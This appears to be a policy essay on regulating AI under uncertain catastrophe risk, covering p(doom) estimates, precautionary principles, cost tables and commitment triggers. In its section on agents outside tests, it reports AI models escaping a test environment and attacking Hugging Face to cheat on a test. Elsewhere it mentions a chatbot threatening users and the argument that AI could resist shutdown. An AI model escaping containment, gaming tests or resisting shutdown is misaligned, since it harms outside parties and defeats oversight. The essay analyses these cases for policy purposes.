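Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a 0% probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extinction estimates cannot support restrictions on AI development, though they accept that better evidence could in theory change this.

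### Uncertainty on both sides

A reader who commented on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor do not give a low estimate themselves, but they claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, which is a prediction about the same unprecedented event. They promised to defend this claim in a later essay. By their own standard, that defence would have to persuade reasonable people who put the risk at 50%, at least if a government relied on it.

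*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that officials cannot avoid using disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned NASA, though they had no large statistical trials to support them. The comparison is helpful but generous to people who worry about AI, because the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights and waiting for warmer weather would have required little sacrifice.

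The same paper considers the objection that anyone could stop any activity by imagining a terrible enough result, however improbable. It answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a claimed probability carries no weight by itself. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would prepare for it without asking for evidence.

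Ignorance alone also can't produce a risk estimate. Suppose that humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works, and that for lack of evidence we give each a 50% chance. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that in a layered model of survival, the relationships between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. For instance, if each safeguard after the first has a 70% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk rises to about 17%. But someone who divided the same protections into six independent safeguards would get less than 2%. Because the estimate depends on how the protections are divided, it can't settle a dispute between people who divide them differently.

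Forecasters have a more practical defence of explicit numbers. An official who calls a danger "remote" can later claim to have meant almost anything, whereas one who says 2% has to explain why it isn't 0.2%, and critics can ask which new facts would change the figure. Narayanan and Kapoor counter with the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission and described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Numbers can evidently be as confusing as words, but they make a judgment easier to challenge, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning.

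Another reader noticed that p(doom), however accurately forecast, does not measure how much a policy would reduce the risk, which is what a regulator needs to know. If we were sure of deflecting any dangerous asteroid, the probability of dying from one would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Likewise, a forecaster may give a low p(doom) because they expect governments to impose strict controls. An official could not then soundly cite that estimate as a reason not to impose them.

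### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to part of this in a footnote about the burden of proof. They acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk as well as to exaggerate it, but they leave those reasons aside. They argue that because high estimates are being used to justify limits on freedom, the people who want the limits must defend the estimates. If somebody demanded restrictive policies based on low estimates, those estimates would deserve the same scrutiny.

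Requiring the state to justify coercion is sensible if developing AI imposes nothing on anyone else, but strangers whom a new model endangers can fairly ask its developer for a justification too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a presumption in favour of situations without coercion is controversial. Someone who dies in an epidemic loses more freedom than a company that has to postpone a product.

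Critics of the rule can't just reverse it and put the burden of proof on developers, because people dispute whether AI development endangers strangers. If a frightening hypothesis were enough to shift the burden, anyone could stop a rival's product by inventing one. A fairer division would consider who can supply the evidence. Developers know how their models behave in tests, so requiring them to produce the results asks little of them. A government that wants to ban a whole line of research should have to provide stronger evidence, because a ban demands much more of developers.

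Barrett and Schmidt offer a way to justify coercion based on contested risk estimates without abandoning public justification. They compare two mistakes, enforcing a law that is wrong and failing to enforce one that is right. A strict ban on laws that some reasonable people reject avoids the first mistake but makes the second more common. They would treat public justification as a weighty consideration that very high moral stakes can override. It would count more heavily against a law when more people object and when their objections are stronger, so a ban on AI development would need a far better defence than a reporting duty.

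Their examples concern disputes about values, such as whether animals or people in the distant future matter. Extinction by AI is different, since it would kill people who everyone agrees matter. An official who overrides objections because the stakes are high must still decide how probable the disaster is, and that probability is what people dispute. The override therefore shows that disagreement alone need not forbid coercion, but the official can't use it to determine whether coercion is justified in this case.

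### Smaller catastrophes and the exception

Narayanan and Kapoor still support policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This exception closely resembles the low bar for public justification, since even a complete sceptic about extinction could accept such policies. Suppose that compulsory security tests cost $2 billion a year and prevent $3 billion of ordinary cybercrime. The sceptic should accept them, and anyone who fears extinction gets some extra protection at no additional cost.

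How much the exception allows depends on the smaller dangers, for which there is better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gives a 62% probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster says 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters were much less worried than experts about extinction in 2022, but they are slightly more worried about an event of this kind.

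Fifty deaths is close to the threshold in the House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, so the bill's supporters don't need to defend any estimate of extinction risk. The match is imperfect, because forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and the bill might not cover an accidental error in a power grid's software. These forecasts are still judgments, but power failures and cyberattacks have happened many times, so people can check the reasoning against real cases.

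The survey also covered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the experts' median probabilities in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
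|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster on this scale could leave billions of survivors, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. They also don't show that experts have become more worried since the 2022 tournament, because the panels differ and the newer figures are conditional on rapid progress. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, the median expert in that tournament gave a 12% chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2%. An official who wanted a single number from the newer figures would also have to estimate how likely rapid progress is.

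Reported cybercrime losses in the United States rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures cited by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI may not account for the whole increase, since ordinary fraud may have grown too. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone can check these forecasts against the FBI's yearly reports, which is impossible for a forecast of extinction.

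### AI agents outside their tests

In 2026 several AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took unauthorised actions against real computer systems. The most serious known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face. Sentinel, a forecasting group, reported that OpenAI's models appeared to have escaped from a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test they were taking. Developers had seen models cheat before, but the scale of this case surprised many of Sentinel's forecasters.

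The Hugging Face break-in shows that an agent can escape a leading developer's containment and harm an outsider without any human intending the attack. A sceptic could have dismissed this as speculation before 2026. The break-in also gives regulators a reason for strict rules on test environments that does not depend on p(doom), because it harmed a real company and a similar attack could harm a hospital.

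The effect on the probability of extinction is much harder to judge. Suppose such a break-in is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at the 2022 experts' median of 3% should move to about 8.5%, and someone who started at the superforecasters' 0.38% should move to about 1.1%. The first estimate is still more than seven times the second. Someone who considers the break-in equally likely in both cases should not change their estimate.

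These incidents cannot yet provide a reliable rate either. Three escapes in a thousand tests would be alarming, but three in a hundred million would suggest that containment nearly always works. Even a precise rate of small incidents would not give the rate of large ones, because nobody has a curve relating the two, as astronomers do for asteroids. An agent that breaks rules to pass a test may also be far from having the goal, or the ability, to resist every attempt to switch it off. People regained control in July, but it would be just as wrong to take comfort from that, since a more capable agent might be harder to stop.

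### From capability to harm in biology

Headlines can easily make a capability sound like a prediction of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm" that could kill millions. Only the second half of that phrase describes a harm. The survey asked 272 experts about 24 risks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they answered anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. IDM adds that many risk frameworks consider even a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, says that anonymity limited the influence of individual interests. The method can reduce pressure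 to conform, but the estimates still depend on the evidence the experts have.

Biology is one of the few fields in which researchers have tried to measure the gap between what a model can do and what people can do with it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability as a precaution. Because the company acted without proof, its decision does not establish that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons, though it is sometimes cited as proof that it can.

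A randomised trial then tested whether mid-2025 models helped novices in a real laboratory, giving some of the 153 participants access to AI and the rest none. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Narayanan and Kapoor want researchers to gather this kind of evidence, measuring how AI changes people's performance at real tasks instead of relying on exam scores.

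The result is a good reason to doubt that those models turned many novices into competent virologists, but it is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which would nearly double the completion rate. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 25% chance of detecting the effect. An 80% chance would have required about 320 people in each group.

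The trial can't settle the matter for the models of 2026, because developers have released much more capable models since it was run and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with them. A newer model might correct the mistakes that stopped most of the novices. But those mistakes might have come from poor technique and contaminated samples, which better advice would do little to prevent. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who can already do the laboratory work and might gain more from help with design. It therefore provides almost no evidence about the small biological-design model, which an expert would use.

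Completing the tasks is still several steps from causing an epidemic. But if a regulator waited for a trial of each new model, the developer might replace the model before the trial ended, because recruiting hundreds of people and teaching them laboratory work takes months.

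## Choosing controls when the risk cannot be estimated

Officials must choose a policy even when they have no reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Many environmental laws and treaties address this with a precautionary principle, a rule that permits or requires action against a serious threat before anyone has established how probable it is. These rules range from weak versions, under which uncertainty does not excuse inaction, to strong versions that ban anything not proved safe.

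### Weak and strong precaution

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a well-known weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version, the Wingspread Declaration. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out.

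In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism that is useful against people who demand certainty. He rejects the strong version, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that the strong version gives no guidance because every option, including inaction, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden.

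Strong precaution forbids both releasing the frontier model with strong cyberattack capability, which might help criminals, and withholding it, which might leave hospitals with security flaws they could have fixed. An official who thinks the principle clearly favours a ban has considered only the first danger. Sunstein suggests that people overlook the other danger because they mind losses more than they value gains, and because they often picture a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is.

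Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong version tells companies to research the risks of their products. If the principle mainly settles who has to produce the evidence, it avoids much of Sunstein's objection. Its effect then depends on what the company has to prove. The supplier of a recruitment tool can show how the tool ranked mothers among a million past applicants. But a duty to prove that a general-purpose model will never help anyone commit a serious crime would amount to a ban, because no company could meet it.

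Sunstein also suggests a way to make the weak version more precise. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence controls. Tiers would then depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the size of the danger. A terrible danger with little evidence behind it would lead to research and reporting duties before a ban.

### Gardiner's narrower rule

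The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a rule between these two versions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is often far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first option, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would yield 15.

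Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees.
- The options that caution rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

An essay in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin strategy. Whether AI meets Gardiner's conditions for using that strategy depends on the danger and the proposed control.

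Auditors can measure bias in a recruitment tool well enough to give reliable probabilities, and ordinary cybercrime at least has yearly loss figures, but there are no reliable probabilities for existential catastrophe. Maximin might therefore suit one danger from a frontier model but not another from the same model.

How much people would lose by caution depends mostly on the control. Incident reports take some staff time, while a halt of several years could delay medical treatments. One defence of maximin is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This is persuasive when the gain is a more convenient phone, but much less so when giving up the gain would also lead to deaths.

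Extinction is unacceptable, but Gardiner's rule also requires that caution guarantee a better outcome, which few controls on AI can do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, and a long delay in development would cost $50 billion and might fail to prevent it. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

| | Delay prevents the catastrophe | Catastrophe happens anyway | No catastrophe in either case |
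|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −50 | −5,050 | −50 |
| No delay | −5,000 | −5,000 | 0 |

Maximin rejects the delay because the worst possible loss is $5,050 billion with it and $5,000 billion without it. For the same reason, it would reject even a $10 million reporting duty that might fail. Minimax regret instead chooses the option whose largest possible mistake is smallest. Deciding against the delay could be a mistake of $4,950 billion, while the delay could waste only $50 billion, so this rule favours the delay. But it also ignores probability, so it would favour the delay even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a billion.

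The remaining condition, that the threat is realistic, is meant to exclude such remote possibilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligent system might resist being switched off or copy itself across the internet, and that there is no guarantee people could stop it. That is too weak a test, because there is no guarantee against most disasters people can imagine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedents and analogies. The break-in at Hugging Face is a precedent for agents that escape a test. There is no precedent for an agent that defeats every attempt to stop it, only the theoretical argument that a system can pursue most goals better if it stays switched on, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that is enough.

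Gardiner's rule therefore doesn't settle the main disputes about AI, which concern controls that are expensive, unreliable or both. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether any single rule can capture what people mean by precaution. Officials can also be cautious without ignoring probabilities. According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), it can make sense to give bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

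### A cheap duty and a costly delay

The $5 trillion catastrophe also shows how much a disputed probability matters to each control. Suppose the $10 million reporting duty would cut the probability of the catastrophe by a relative 5%, for example from 1% to 0.95%, and the $50 billion delay would cut it by a relative 30%. Each control is then worth $5 trillion multiplied by the original probability and by the relative cut.

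| Probability without either control | Value of the reporting duty | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $25 million | $150 million |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $15 billion |
| 3.3% | $8.3 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $25 billion | $150 billion |

The duty is worth more than its $10 million cost in every row. The delay pays only if the probability is above

$50 billion ÷ (30% × $5 trillion) ≈ 3.3%.

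People whose estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a thousand can therefore agree on the duty but not on the delay. Uncertainty about the probability weakens the case for burdensome tiers of regulation far more than the case for light ones.

These results assume that we know how much each control would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured either. At a probability of 0.01%, the duty has to cut the risk by at least 2% of its value to be justified. If officials never read the reports, the duty achieves nothing. If the delay cut the risk by only 10%, it would be justified only above a probability of 10%. If the delay gave the lead to a less careful foreign company, it could increase the risk, and then it would not be justified at any probability.

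The example also assigns a dollar value to deaths and gives the worst outcome no extra weight. If officials counted the catastrophe as twice as bad, the break-even point for the delay would fall to about 1.7%. For a catastrophe that cost $1,000 trillion, it would fall to about 0.017%. Officials therefore have to compare the cost of a control with the size of the disaster, and a $50 billion delay is cheap if it lowers the risk of extinction.

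A wide range of estimates isn't necessarily a reason to reject the delay either. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 10% equally likely could average them to get about 5% and support the delay, or average their orders of magnitude to get about 0.3% and oppose it. Officials who cannot defend their method of averaging have no good answer to people who prefer another one.

### How much evidence to wait for

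Reporting duties also produce information, which is central to a dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need.

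They distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule and a compulsory nutrition label is the second. They argue that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce labelling and reporting requirements now.

Companies have motives to keep evidence of risk to themselves. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and according to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on it. The researchers also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court.

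A good safety record may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke up on its tenth. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would survive its first nine flights about 39% of the time.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation, and note that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that the article did not list. Those ties are a reason to check the researchers' argument, but they do not refute it. The two sides disagree less than this criticism suggests, because the seventeen demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that generate evidence, and they count simulations and historical comparisons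 as evidence, as well as observed harm. They note that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

There is still dispute over how much evidence a burdensome rule needs, and over which rules are burdensome. Casper and colleagues consider the drawbacks of registering large models practically negligible, which seems right if registration means filling in a form. But their fifteen measures also include independent risk assessments, which could take up much of a small developer's budget. Information is also useful only if it could change someone's decision, so a ministry that may never act on the reports has little reason to collect them.

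Experts could take a very long time to agree. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, because the technology keeps changing quickly.

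### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

Waiting is worthwhile if it brings useful information before the harm occurs. Suppose a year of research would show whether the probability of the $5 trillion catastrophe is 0.01% or 10%, and the two are now equally likely. Starting the long delay immediately would bring an average net gain of about $25 billion. If officials instead let development continue for the year and impose the delay only if the probability turns out to be 10%, they gain $100 billion half the time, an average of $50 billion. Waiting is better, provided no catastrophe can happen during the year.

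If half the danger falls within that year, however, waiting is worse, because the later delay could prevent only half as much harm and its average net gain would fall to $12.5 billion. In this example, officials should act immediately if more than about a third of the danger comes before the research is finished.

The argument from irreversibility can also favour holding back a model while researchers study it. A laboratory can still publish its biological-design model after waiting three months, but it cannot take the model back once it is published. A long delay causes irreversible losses too, because some patients will die before a treatment arrives and a small laboratory may run out of money. We therefore have to ask which losses are permanent in each case, instead of assuming that irreversibility always supports regulation.

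Laws can also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to show that early technical choices can persist long after their risks become clear. This is a reason to consider safety early, and equally a reason to be careful with the first law, because companies will build their compliance departments around its triggers and may resist later changes.

One compromise is to build the means of pausing AI development before deciding whether to use them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose tracking advanced chips and designing hardware that can limit large training runs. One of them is from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, but they admit that some of the hardware is not ready. The ability to pause would be valuable if the evidence suddenly became more alarming. But officials could misuse it,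 an objection that also applies to Bostrom's standby surveillance system. A register of large computing clusters would be a safer first step than remote control over them.

### Commitments made in advance

Governments and companies can also agree in advance that a certain control will follow if a test shows a certain capability. People who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still accept such a rule. A sceptic who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the test will ever trigger the $50 billion delay would put the expected cost of the promise at only $50 million. Someone who fears a catastrophe gets the delay in the case that worries them most. Fixing the rule early also makes it harder for officials to invent a standard to use against a company they dislike.

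AI companies have made commitments of this kind. Bommasani and colleagues report that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold, meaning that a revised version might reach a critical level of cyberattack capability within months.

An early warning is useful because test results can come too late. If the measured capability of new models doubles every four months and a reliable test takes two months, the newest model could be about 41% more capable than the one tested by the time the results are ready. To give officials time to respond, the trigger would then have to be set at about 70% of the dangerous level.

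Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that tests for dangerous capabilities also have a gap, because they do not cover unknown ways a model might fail. They would therefore use training compute as the main trigger and test results to adjust it, although this approach would still miss the small biological model.

People may also disagree about what a test result means. In June 2026 officials treated Amazon's jailbreak as a cyberweapon, while Anthropic called it trivial. A promise to suspend any model that proved dangerous would not have settled that disagreement. The rule has to specify who runs the test, who interprets the result, and what happens if it is unclear.

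A rule that says "restrict the model if the test shows danger" lets a developer proceed after an inconclusive test, but one that says "restrict it unless the test rules danger out" does not. The stricter wording makes sense for a control that is brief or imposes little burden, such as holding a release for two weeks while a second team repeats the test. If the control were a delay of several years, the stricter wording would again require developers to prove that a general-purpose model is harmless.

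A company can abandon a commitment it made itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A statute is harder to abandon because the legislature has to repeal it in public, but this also makes a bad trigger harder to correct.

### The imminence requirement

The House bill and Anthropic's draft would let the government suspend a model only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. That limit would stop officials from banning a line of research because they imagine it causing a disaster in 2050. When harm is close, the evidence is usually better and there is less time to try milder measures. The official in Mill's bridge example may seize the walker partly because there is no time to warn him.

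How soon a harm would occur is a poor guide to whether officials can still prevent it. Suppose a laboratory will publish its biological-design model on Friday, and an attacker would need two years to turn one of the model's designs into a weapon. On Thursday, a strict judge might say the attack isn't imminent because it is two years away. By Saturday, thousands of people may have copies of the model, and an order to stop publication would be useless. The House bill's wording also covers "present" risks, which might allow officials to act in time, but a narrower definition would not.

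Imminent harm does not always justify suspending a model. Criminals might be about to misuse a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but if the developer can close their accounts in an hour, suspending the model for everyone is unnecessary. Lawmakers could ask whether waiting would lose the last good chance to prevent the harm, instead of whether the harm is imminent. They would still need to require strong evidence of the danger, because an official could describe almost any release as the last chance to stop something.

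Even this version of the requirement makes sense only for emergency orders. A legislature can require driving tests without showing that a particular learner is about to crash, and it can likewise require safety tests for AI models. Ordinary regulation also has to deal with dangers that may build up without ever becoming imminent, such as hospitals and power companies slowly coming to depend on systems that nobody can safely switch off.
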